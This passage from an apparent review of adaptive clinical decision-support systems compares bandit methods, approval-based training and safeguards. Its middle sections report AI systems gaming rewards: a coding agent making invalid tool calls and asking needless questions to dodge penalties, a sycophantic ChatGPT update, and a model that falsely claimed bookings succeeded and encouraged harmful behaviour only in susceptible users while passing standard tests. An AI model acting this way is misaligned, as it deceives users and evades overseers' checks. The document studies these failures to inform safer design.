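Li and colleagues tested the prototype on past intensive-care data from several centers, with 1,309 records and 7,447 ventilator settings. The system saw the patient's condition and current settings and had to predict the next change that clinicians had made. Experts also rated its recommendations in 100 cycles on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the results with GPT-5.2 as the underlying language model.

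| Version | Replay error (lower is better) | Acceptability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.343 | 2.75 | 2.43 |
| System without flow curves or preferences | 0.158 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| System without preferences | 0.128 | 3.81 | 4.32 |
| Full system | 0.102 | 4.09 | 4.46 |

Adding preferences reduced the replay error by a fifth and raised the acceptability rating by 0.28 points and the safety rating by 0.14. Nearly all the safety improvement over the language model alone came from the rest of the system, which includes the fixed checks.

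The higher safety rating is mild evidence against preference drift, since the experts did not think adapting to clinicians had made the advice more dangerous. However, the differences are small, and Li and colleagues report neither the statistical uncertainty nor the number of experts. The experts would also be unlikely to object to a habit they shared with the clinicians.

The lower replay error is even harder to interpret, because replay scores a system on how closely it matches what clinicians did. Suppose clinicians usually left the oxygen concentration at 50% when 40% would have been enough. In those cases, replay would give a proposal of 50% a perfect score and count 40% as an error. The replay error would therefore have fallen even if the bandit had learned only clinicians' habits, good and bad.

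Replay also can't show what would have happened if clinicians had followed the system's advice. After each prediction, the test moves to the patient's next recorded condition, which resulted from the settings clinicians chose. Li and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes, such as survival or time on the ventilator.

#### Counting rejections as regret

The prototype's regret for a cycle is the number of proposals the clinician rejects before accepting one. If she accepts the third proposal, the regret is 2. This measures the clinician's inconvenience. A system that always proposed the setting she already intended to use would have zero regret, even if a different setting would have been better for every patient.

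Regret tended to fall over 100 cycles with a single clinician. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the system adapting to her preferences. But she might also have adapted to the system, had easier cases toward the end, or become less critical. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the system with a version whose preferences stayed fixed, using several clinicians and randomly ordered cases.

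Long cycle times could also push clinicians to accept proposals. An average cycle took 305 seconds on the researchers' hardware. A clinician who rejects a proposal has to wait for another one, so she may accept settings that are merely good enough. The bandit would then count an acceptance made out of impatience as a preference for those settings.

#### Cycles without an acceptance

The system limits the number of proposals in a cycle, and it is unclear what it learns if the clinician rejects them all. Li and colleagues say in their text that the bandit updates only after an acceptance, but their pseudocode also updates it after the last proposal is rejected, when there are no accepted settings to use.

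If the system skips the update, it learns nothing from the cases in which the clinician disagreed with it most, and her preferences appear closer to its proposals than they are. If it updates anyway, it does so without knowing what she wanted. The obvious remedy would be to record the settings she then chose herself, which would let the system compare them with its own proposal, as a rejection alone does not.

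There is a similar gap when the system decides to leave the settings alone. It goes straight to writing its summary without asking the clinician to accept or reject anything, so if the decision was wrong, there is no rejection to learn from. One of the twelve preferences is a tendency to wait when information is lacking. If a clinician has this preference and the system proposes fewer changes as a result, it will also get less feedback on whether waiting was right.

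### Rewarding correct decisions

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses a contextual bandit to adapt to individuals. Its system, Modiste, chooses whether to show a person a model's prediction, the consensus of several experts, or no help, rather than choosing what to recommend. The person then answers the question, and the bandit's reward depends on whether the answer is correct, regardless of whether the person followed the help.

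Modiste and the shingles filter can both show nothing, but the filter hides an alert if the clinician is likely to ignore it, whereas Modiste withholds help if the person is likely to do better without it. If a doctor habitually ignored a warning and made mistakes as a result, the filter would stop showing the warning and would not record the mistakes. Modiste would record them as errors and could try other help, such as showing her the experts' consensus.

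Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 online workers, none of them recruited as clinicians. Thirty of them each identified animals in 100 pictures, in a task designed so that the model was reliable for some animals and the expert consensus for others. By the end, the better of two versions of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed kind of help. It also beat a policy learned from other people, which suggests that adapting to the individual had some value.

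The other 50 workers answered quiz questions, with or without help from a language model. Those using Modiste did better than people without help but no better than people who always saw the model's answers. Most participants benefited from the model on nearly every topic, so Modiste could gain little by adapting. The main exception was mathematics, where Modiste often learned to hide the model's answers from people who were good at the subject.

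This reward is only possible if someone knows the right answer, and Modiste requires that answer immediately after each decision. A hospital could meet this condition in training by using old scans whose diagnoses are now clear, but it could rarely do so for treatment. Bhatt and colleagues name delayed feedback as a problem for future work.

### Learning only from an expert's answer

*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) reverses the usual roles, so that the human decides first and the software responds. In its main example, a junior clinician diagnoses a patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. The software can then accept the diagnosis, replace it with its own or ask a senior doctor to examine the patient. Each request carries a penalty, but the software learns only from the senior doctor's diagnoses, which are treated as correct.

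A simple version of the software compares the expected penalties of the three options. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that the junior clinician is right and a 60% chance that its own diagnosis is right. The penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis, 0.1 for correcting the clinician and 0.6 for asking the senior doctor.

- Accepting has an expected cost of 0.7, the probability that the clinician is wrong.
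- Intervening has an expected cost of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.
- Asking costs 0.6.

The software intervenes. But if it is wrong about its own accuracy, it may never ask, and the error may go undetected. Jarrett and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty for asking according to how much the answer is likely to improve the model. If this lowered the penalty to 0.3, the software would ask. The reduction shrinks as the model improves, because each new answer improves it less.

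Ordinary bandit algorithms do badly at this task because accepting and intervening both affect the patient, but neither shows who was right. An algorithm that explores by switching between them takes risks without learning anything. This problem is easy to miss in a clinical system that learns from acceptance, because the clinician's response always gives the algorithm a reward, even though it doesn't show whether the advice was correct.

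Jarrett and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, including one on Alzheimer's disease and one on cystic fibrosis. In 2,000 decisions about the Alzheimer's patients, it wrongly accepted an average of 90 human diagnoses. A comparison method that queried the expert equally often, regardless of how informative each answer would be, wrongly accepted 128. For cystic fibrosis, the figures were 80 and 93.

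These tests used a simulated human instead of clinicians. The simulated human made random mistakes, whereas a real clinician with a bad habit would repeat the same mistake. This difference may matter less than it would for a bandit that learns from acceptance, because the software never treats the junior clinician's decisions as correct answers. Jarrett and colleagues also assume that all mistakes are equally serious, so missing a patient at risk of dementia counts the same as a false alarm.

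The method depends above all on the expert being right. The expert's answers were correct by definition in the simulations, but in a hospital they would be another clinician's opinion, based on a fuller examination. If senior doctors shared their junior colleagues' habits, the software would learn those habits.

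## Accept-and-reject learning in products outside medicine

Software companies have trained models on users' approval at a far larger scale than the clinical projects described so far, and several have published the results. Most of their users were programming or chatting, so these accounts can show how heavy optimization for approval affects a system, but not how clinicians would respond to such a system.

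### A reward that favors silence

A coding assistant has to choose whether to show a suggestion, much as an alert system has to choose whether to show an alert. A good suggestion saves the programmer time, but a bad one is distracting. GitHub Copilot, for example, displays suggested code in gray at the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when a suggestion is worth the interruption. On average, it saves time only if the probability of acceptance is higher than

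The ratio is the time spent reading a code suggestion and waiting for it, divided by the time to write the code by hand minus the time to correct an accepted suggestion.

With invented times of 5 seconds to read, 1 second to wait, 40 seconds to write and 10 seconds to correct, the threshold is (5 + 1)/(40 − 10), or 20%.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the coding company Cursor built such a threshold into its training. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

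0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance and showing nothing otherwise. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers would probably have rejected most of the suggestions that disappeared, so removing them was a clear improvement for a coding tool.

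Companies can get similar results without using acceptance as the reward. GitHub used grades from a large reasoning model to refine a model that suggests edits. One release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. Acceptance still helped GitHub decide which version to release.

#### The same reward applied to an alert

In an invented example, clinicians accept an alert 10% of the time, and each acceptance prevents a serious injury. Under Cursor's simplified reward, showing the alert earns an average of 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the system learns not to show it. Withholding 1,000 of these alerts raises the total reward from −150 to 0, but 100 more patients are seriously injured.

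A designer could prevent this by changing the reward for an acceptance and the penalty for a rejection. If the reward is a and the penalty is b, the threshold is b/(a + b). To keep an alert that clinicians accept 10% of the time, the reward must be more than nine times the penalty. A hospital that considered one prevented injury worth 99 needless interruptions would set the threshold at 1%.

That ratio would make no sense for a reminder to record a patient's weight, so a hospital can't use one threshold for every alert. Coding tools can use a single threshold more easily because a programmer who doesn't get a suggestion usually loses only the time it takes to write the code by hand. The filter that Poly and colleagues tested had no information about how serious the possible harm was, so it could not have adjusted its threshold to match.

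Mozannar and colleagues note that a rejected suggestion may still be useful, but their method ignores this possibility. Similarly, a doctor might override a drug-interaction warning but monitor the patient more closely because of it.

### Easy suggestions

Relying on acceptance can also distort what a system suggests. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance using data from 535 programmers, then used it to rank partial solutions to 164 programming problems. Each was the beginning of a correct solution, ranging from its first token (a word or symbol) to the complete solution.

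When the programmer had already written a line or more, the suggestion the model ranked highest was in the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token. Mozannar and colleagues had expected this bias toward short suggestions, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. But they caution that the model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

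GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor a large number of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning with other rewards produced overlong suggestions full of comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

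Treatment advice often has several parts too. Suppose a plan has three steps, each with an independent 80% chance of being acceptable to the clinician (invented numbers). Clinicians would accept the whole plan 51% of the time but the first step alone 80% of the time, so a bandit that could recommend either would learn to recommend only the first step. A programmer who accepts one line of code is soon offered the next, but when a clinician accepts the first step, the patient may never get the rest of the plan.

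Checking a signal before training on it may not reveal such problems. Han and colleagues chose to train their chatbot on hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. That correlation did not indicate that training on hearts would make the chatbot say goodbye too often.

### Avoiding penalties in Cursor's coding agent

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits code, reads files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the agent also learned two ways to avoid penalties.

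One problem involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call, and it learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company discovered the problem.

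In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, even when there was no need. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

A clinical system could have similar loopholes. The ventilator prototype would have one if it skipped its update whenever a clinician rejected every proposal. A system that lost points for rejected treatments but not for requesting more tests could learn to keep requesting tests.

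#### Would users expose the problem?

Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use increases this risk, but argue that it also makes hacking harder to get away with. In their view, people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt at hacking "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

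This argument is reasonable for code, because programmers can often tell quickly whether an edit works, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. Even so, the company caught the needless questions through its monitoring, after users' responses had already helped to train that behavior.

The argument is much weaker in medicine, where harm may take weeks to appear. A system updated every five hours would go through 144 versions before a patient's 30-day blood pressure reading arrived. Harm can also stay hidden, because a clinician can't complain about a warning she never saw and the injured patient may go to a different hospital.

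Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, because users would judge finished work instead of single edits. Clinicians could also give feedback later, once they knew how a patient had responded, though that would slow the learning.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

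The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as improvements to memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

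OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that could affect the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Trials that measure user approval are poorly suited to detecting harm caused by optimizing for approval.

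#### Approval doesn't always favor flattery

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user. In the dataset with the strongest preference, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the dataset with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

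However, the results depended on who was judging and how. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, people slightly favored the less agreeable one. Clinicians' professional standards might therefore protect against some of this bias, but these datasets can't show whether they do.

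Personalization had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training. The ventilator prototype also gives its language models a description of the clinician, but its safety ratings were slightly higher with that description, which suggests that a profile may not always do harm.

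### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a language model on user approval. They started with a small model that already had safety training and used other language models to simulate users and rate its answers. They then repeatedly retrained the small model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

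In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned an error. The model learned in training to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful behavior, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from clues in the conversation and encourage the behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as before training.

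The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking task, though, it led the model to stop falsely claiming success and instead steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. But two of their reasons why people might reward bad answers also apply to clinicians, who may respond before any harm appears and may not see everything the system has done.

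### Large models and fixed menus

Tab, Composer and the chatbots write their own output, so training can lead them to produce responses that nobody listed in advance. A small bandit can only choose from its list of options, which rules out some of these failures.

| Behavior in the larger systems | Could a bandit with a fixed menu learn it? |
|---|---|
| Staying silent when acceptance is unlikely | Yes, if silence is an option |
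| Favoring short or partial suggestions | Yes, if the menu includes them |
| Asking needless questions | Yes, if it can request more information or tests |
| Making broken tool calls | No, but discarding some responses could still bias its learning |
| Claiming false success | No, if people wrote and checked every message |
| Treating susceptible users differently | Yes, if the context identifies the user |

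A hospital could find it hard to notice a bandit treating users differently. If one clinician in a department of 50 (2%) always dismissed a certain warning, a bandit that knew who was on duty could learn to hide it from her alone, and the department's overall figures would barely change.

A hospital can check every item on a fixed menu before anyone uses the system, which is impossible with a model that writes its own suggestions. The hospital would also have to check when the bandit chooses each item, because a recommendation that is generally safe can be wrong for a particular patient.

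Some products fall between the two types. Jackson and colleagues describe an early Copilot filter that used 11 pieces of information to score each suggestion and hid any that scored below 15%. The filter could only show or hide suggestions, which a large language model wrote. The ventilator prototype also combines a small bandit with language models, so someone who checked the bandit's twelve preferences would not see every setting the system might propose.

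## Safeguards built into the learning algorithm

Besides checking a bandit's options in advance, researchers have proposed safeguards that restrict the algorithm's choices, change its reward or bring back options it has dropped. Like capability weighting, most are supported by theorems, simulations or argument.

### Fixed limits outside the learner

The simplest safeguard is a rule that the learning algorithm can't change. Fixed checks of this kind may have contributed to the ventilator prototype's high safety ratings. A hospital could require its software to show every warning about a severe allergy. The bandit in the earlier example could then never learn to hide these warnings, however often tired doctors dismissed them.

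Safety rules prevent dangers someone has foreseen, but they don't ensure that the advice they allow is good. Treatments A and B are both permissible, so a safety rule wouldn't stop a system from settling on A.

Learning methods that obey the same safety rules can differ widely in predicted benefit. In *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026) describe a system that recommends treatments using a digital twin, a model that simulates how a particular patient would respond to each option. They compared their learning method with four others on artificial patients and on the records of 587 patients with ovarian cancer. All five methods obeyed the safety rules 100% of the time, but on the cancer data, the total benefit that the simulation predicted ranged from 1.58 for the worst method to 33.26 for the best.

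Full compliance was also easy to achieve on the cancer data, because none of the rules that Qin and colleagues list depends on which drugs the system recommends. The rules check that the record contains a valid cancer stage and tumor status, and that the patient is between 18 and 90 and in reasonable general condition.

Another limit does affect the choice of drugs, because the system considers only treatments that clinicians were sufficiently likely to choose for similar patients in the past. This rules out combinations with no evidence behind them, but also any better treatment that clinicians have rarely used. If the threshold were 5% and clinicians had given treatment B to 3% of suitable patients (invented numbers), the system could never recommend B. In five sample cases, its top recommendation always matched the treatment the patient had received, including for two patients whose records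 show a tumor afterwards.

### Learning only style

A designer could let the bandit adapt how the system presents advice, such as its order and level of detail, while a separate process chooses the treatment. Clinicians' responses then couldn't shift the choice of treatment toward habit. Support for this design comes from argument rather than from any comparison with a system that adapts freely.

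It is also hard to say what counts as style. Of the twelve preferences that Li and colleagues let their ventilator bandit learn, only three look like style: small steps, assertive steps and adjusting one key setting first. Even these aren't always matters of style, since a patient in danger may need a large change quickly.

Presentation can also influence decisions, as with the traffic-light ratings in the experiment by Qazi and colleagues and the confirmation step in SimClinician. A bandit that controls only how advice is presented, but is still rewarded when clinicians accept it, could therefore learn to make wrong advice more persuasive.

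### Limits on harm to each patient

Some bandits learn about harm as well as benefit. After each choice, the algorithm receives both a reward and a cost, such as a measure of side effects, and it must keep the cost below a limit τ. Most of these algorithms limit only the expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, point out that individual patients can still suffer serious harm if the effects vary widely around an acceptable average. They require instead that, for every patient t,

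P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Cₜ is the cost that actually occurs and δ is the tolerated risk of exceeding the limit.

In their model, the algorithm chooses a dose. A higher dose increases the benefit, the side effects and the unpredictability of both. For each new patient, the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates from earlier patients how benefit and side effects depend on a patient's characteristics, with a margin of error for each estimate.
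2. It takes the worst plausible estimate of the side effects, adds an allowance for random variation, and finds the highest dose that stays within the limit.
3. Within that range, it chooses the dose with the best plausible benefit.

As an invented example, suppose the full dose has an expected cost of 0.5, equal to the limit. The cost is proportional to the dose, and its random variation at full dose has a standard deviation of 0.2. A rule that limits only expected cost allows the full dose, although about half the patients who take it will exceed the limit. With δ set at 1%, the stricter rule allows only about 45% of the full dose.

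Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that, with high probability, the doses their algorithm chooses satisfy the limit. Its regret, measured against the best policy that satisfies the same limit, grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so the average loss per patient shrinks toward zero. In simulations, costs exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13 to 24% for an algorithm that limited only the expected cost.

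They also ran the algorithm on battery data, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost, and left clinical tests for later. They fitted their own linear model to part of the data and treated the result as the truth, so the test couldn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

The guarantee still permits some harm, since up to 100 patients in 10,000 may exceed the limit when δ is 1%. The method also needs to observe harm soon after each dose, but a drug injury may take weeks to appear.

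A more basic problem for decision support is the assumption that a dose of zero is always safe. A zero dose causes no side effects, but untreated patients can also come to harm. For allergy warnings, the equivalent of a zero dose is showing no warning, which is the dangerous choice.

Chittepu and colleagues have a similar method for language models. They use people's comparisons to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harmfulness. They then train the language model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on average harm and test it on held-out data. If they can't be confident that average harm is low enough, the method returns no new model and developers can keep the old one. The researchers prove that the chance of returning an unsafe model stays below a level the developers choose.

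"Unsafe" here means that the harm model's average score is too high, so the criticism of expected costs also applies to this method. The harm model also learns from human judgements. If a hospital trained one on clinicians' judgements, the hospital would get no warning of harms that the clinicians had failed to recognize.

### Conservative bandits

A conservative bandit must never do much worse than a known baseline, such as a hospital's usual practice. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) formulates this rule for a fixed default option, and *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends it to contextual bandits. At all times, the bandit's total expected reward must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's, where α is the share of the baseline reward that the hospital is willing to risk.

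Under this rule, the algorithm builds up a margin by following usual practice and may try an unfamiliar option only if the margin covers the worst plausible result. Suppose, for illustration, that usual practice helps 50% of patients and α is 5%. Each patient who gets usual practice then adds 0.025 to the margin. If the unfamiliar option might help nobody, each trial uses 0.475, so the first has to wait until the 20th patient. At that rate, the algorithm could try the option on at most 50 of the first 1,000 patients. If the early results are good, the worst plausible result improves and each trial uses less of the margin.

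Kazerouni and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, their algorithm satisfies the rule at every step. They also prove that satisfying it adds only a fixed amount to the total regret, however long the algorithm runs.

The rule limits the total loss but not how it is spread across patients, so all 50 patients in the example could have kidney disease. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. Even then, expected reward is a poor guide to how any one patient will fare. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that when one decision affects later ones, an algorithm can satisfy a rule about long-run averages and still perform poorly in practice.

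The choice of reward matters even more. Suppose the baseline is to recommend A, α is 5% and the reward is acceptance. The average acceptance rate must then stay above 76% (95% of the baseline's 80%), so the system can show B to at most 13% of patients, and the safeguard keeps recommendations close to clinicians' habit. If the reward is benefit to patients, the system can show B to everyone, because 60% of patients benefit from B and 50% from A.

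### Asking an expert when uncertain

A system can also refer its hardest decisions to a person. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, let a bandit consult an expert only when its entropy is above a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the bandit spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), summed over the options a,

where π(a) is the probability that the bandit chooses option a. With two options, the entropy is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0 if the bandit always picks the same one. When the bandit asks for help, the expert either chooses the option directly or imposes a penalty if the bandit's choice was not one the expert would recommend.

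Seraj and colleagues tested bandits that can ask an expert for help. The task was to pick correct labels for items in three datasets, and a program simulated the expert, giving correct answers at a set rate. These bandits outperformed the comparison methods while asking for help in fewer than 30% of training steps.

More accurate experts didn't always produce better results. On one dataset, an algorithm whose expert chose the option directly had an average regret of 111 when the expert was right 20% of the time and 175 when the expert was right 60%. Seraj and colleagues suggest that a poor expert's random answers made the algorithm try more options, but a hospital could not use poor advice for that purpose.

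This safeguard doesn't catch preference drift, because a bandit that has drifted is no longer uncertain. The earlier system with a weak reference penalty ended up recommending A 95% of the time. Its entropy is only 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 would never trigger a query about these patients. More acceptances of A would lower the entropy further.

The digital-twin system instead measures uncertainty by comparing the predictions of five models, and it asks for help if they disagree too much. Qin and colleagues report that it asked for help in 13.1% of the artificial cases and 39.9% of the cancer cases, while the four other methods asked in 41 to 57% of the cancer cases. Requests in 40% of cases might still be too many for a busy clinic.

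In these tests, however, a model trained on past data answered in place of the clinician. The results therefore show how often the system would query a clinician, but not whether the clinician's answers would improve it. The five models also learned from the same records, so they can all make the same mistake. Random audits, such as those that Ghasemi and Crowley propose, can catch these mistakes because they don't depend on the system's uncertainty.

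### Rewards from outcomes and hindsight

The most direct remedy for preference drift is to stop rewarding acceptance. One alternative is to train on hindsight ratings, which are given after the result is known, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping assistant. In their study, 200 people used either this assistant or one trained on immediate ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
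|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating right after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The participants' first ratings barely distinguished a harmful assistant from a useful one.

Training used simulated outcomes, so there was no need to wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead people, as long as the assistant's claims can't influence the simulation. But an inaccurate simulator can favor the wrong treatment, for example if it was trained on records in which frailer patients got the better drug more often.

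The digital twin has this problem too. Qin and colleagues train their outcome model to describe a patient's health in a way that doesn't reveal which treatment the patient received. This reduces the bias from recorded differences between patients, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from unrecorded ones. They also measured the benefit of the recommendations inside the digital twin, so the best method's score of 33.26 is the twin's prediction. The cancer data set aside for testing covered only 59 patients.

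#### Delay and overrides

Real outcomes avoid the errors of a simulator, but they arrive late. Suppose a system advises on 100 patients a day and the outcome is hospital admission within 90 days (invented numbers). It will have advised on 9,000 patients before it has the first complete result. Blood pressure at 30 days would be available sooner, but it is only a proxy for long-term outcomes.

Overrides also make outcomes harder to learn from. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) proves that any overrides by a physician worsen the known regret bounds for a problem with two options and yes-or-no rewards, and it adapts Thompson sampling to allow for them.

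*Instrument-Armed Bandits* borrows a method from economics for separating the effect of a treatment from the effect of who receives it. It treats the recommendation as an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by influencing the treatment. Suppose the system randomly shows A or B, with the same invented numbers as before. When it shows B, 60% of patients benefit, compared with 50% when it shows A. Showing B raises the share of patients who get B from 0 to 50%. Dividing the 10-point gain by one half gives 20 points, the true advantage of B over usual practice.

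The calculation works even if clinicians give B mainly to their more robust patients, but the result then applies only to those patients. The calculation also requires the system to choose some of its recommendations at random.

### Showing dropped advice again

Outcomes can't correct a recommendation that the system no longer makes, which Singh and colleagues call the no-self-correction problem. They propose bringing back some of these recommendations occasionally, but they support this only with argument and don't say how often the system should do it or for which patients.

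Re-display gives clinicians another chance to respond, but they may reject the advice again for the same reasons. The new overrides would then appear to confirm that the system was right to drop it. Re-display works best if something has changed, for example if the clinic can now arrange the necessary blood tests. Otherwise the system has to use outcomes, which takes far more data.

Evidence that clinicians reject B can build up much faster than evidence that B helps more patients. Suppose that a system has dropped B, that the results of showing A are well established, and that the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. It takes about 16 showings of B to detect that clinicians accept it 50% of the time, compared with 80% for A. It takes about 190 to detect that 60% of patients benefit from B, compared with 50% for A. If the system shows B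 to 1% of patients, it needs about 19,000 patients to reach 190 showings, which could take years for an uncommon disease.

### The dispute about exploration

Re-display and random recommendations are both forms of exploration, and researchers disagree about how much exploration is justified in patient care. A bandit can't discover that it has underrated an option unless it tries the option again. The main objection is that some patients then get advice that the system itself estimates to be worse. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) notes that this may be unethical in medicine.

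They also prove that exploration is sometimes unnecessary. If there are two options and patients vary enough, each option will look best for some patients. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that looks best, will then keep learning about both, and its regret will grow no faster than that of the best exploring algorithms. With more options or less varied patients, the greedy algorithm can get stuck on a worse option forever.

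As a compromise, Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First. It starts without exploring and runs a statistical test to see whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they aren't, it begins to explore. In simulations, Greedy-First did better than algorithms that explore from the start. A hospital could also respond to a failed test by deciding whether the neglected option is worth trying on patients.

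These results assume that the reward measures what matters. If the reward is whether doctors accept a recommendation, exploration puts patients at risk only to find out what their doctors like, which is very hard to justify.

#### Would clinicians trust a system that explores?

Clinicians may also object to getting different advice about two similar patients, as Adam and colleagues warned. Qin and colleagues consider consistency critical to physicians' confidence, though they did not measure that confidence. They report that their system's recommendations varied less than those of one competing method.

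Other evidence is indirect. In user studies reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), an update made an AI system more accurate but introduced new kinds of errors. People working with it did worse than before because they had to relearn when to rely on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust fell sharply after an error even though the system was performing as well as expected. Neither source tests deliberate exploration, so nobody knows how much it would reduce trust.

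Clinicians' trust isn't always a good guide. Those interviewed for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* trusted a warning score more when it matched their own impression of the patient. A system trained above all to keep their trust would learn to agree with them, which is the drift that exploration is supposed to correct.

A hospital could lower the risk by exploring only among treatments that guidelines support and experts disagree about, and by telling clinicians that it is doing so. It could also vary the advice by department or by month, so that each clinician gets consistent recommendations for a while. Exploration would then resemble a clinical trial, and like a trial it would be worth the risk only if someone measured the outcomes.

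The table matches each safeguard to the failure it addresses.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Support so far | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Foreseeable dangers, such as hiding an allergy warning | Argument, expert ratings of a prototype | Poor advice within the limits |
| Learning only style | Habits changing the content of advice | Argument | Persuasive presentation of wrong advice |
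| Limit on actual harm | Severe side effects in individual patients | Theorem, simulation | Delayed harm, and harm from doing nothing |
| Conservative bandit | Large losses while the system learns | Theorem, simulation | Losses concentrated in one group, and a wrong reward |
| Asking when uncertain | Mistakes in unclear cases | Simulation with artificial experts | Confident mistakes |
| Hindsight judgements | Approval based on false expectations | Simulation, study of 200 shoppers | Errors in simulated outcomes |
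| Rewards from outcomes | Preference drift | Theorem, simulation | Delay, and differences between treated groups |
| Re-display | Suppression of correct advice | Argument | Repeated rejection for the same reasons |
| Exploration | Getting stuck on a worse option | Theorem, simulation | Risk to patients, and possible loss of trust |

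## Control of updates: review, monitoring and regulation

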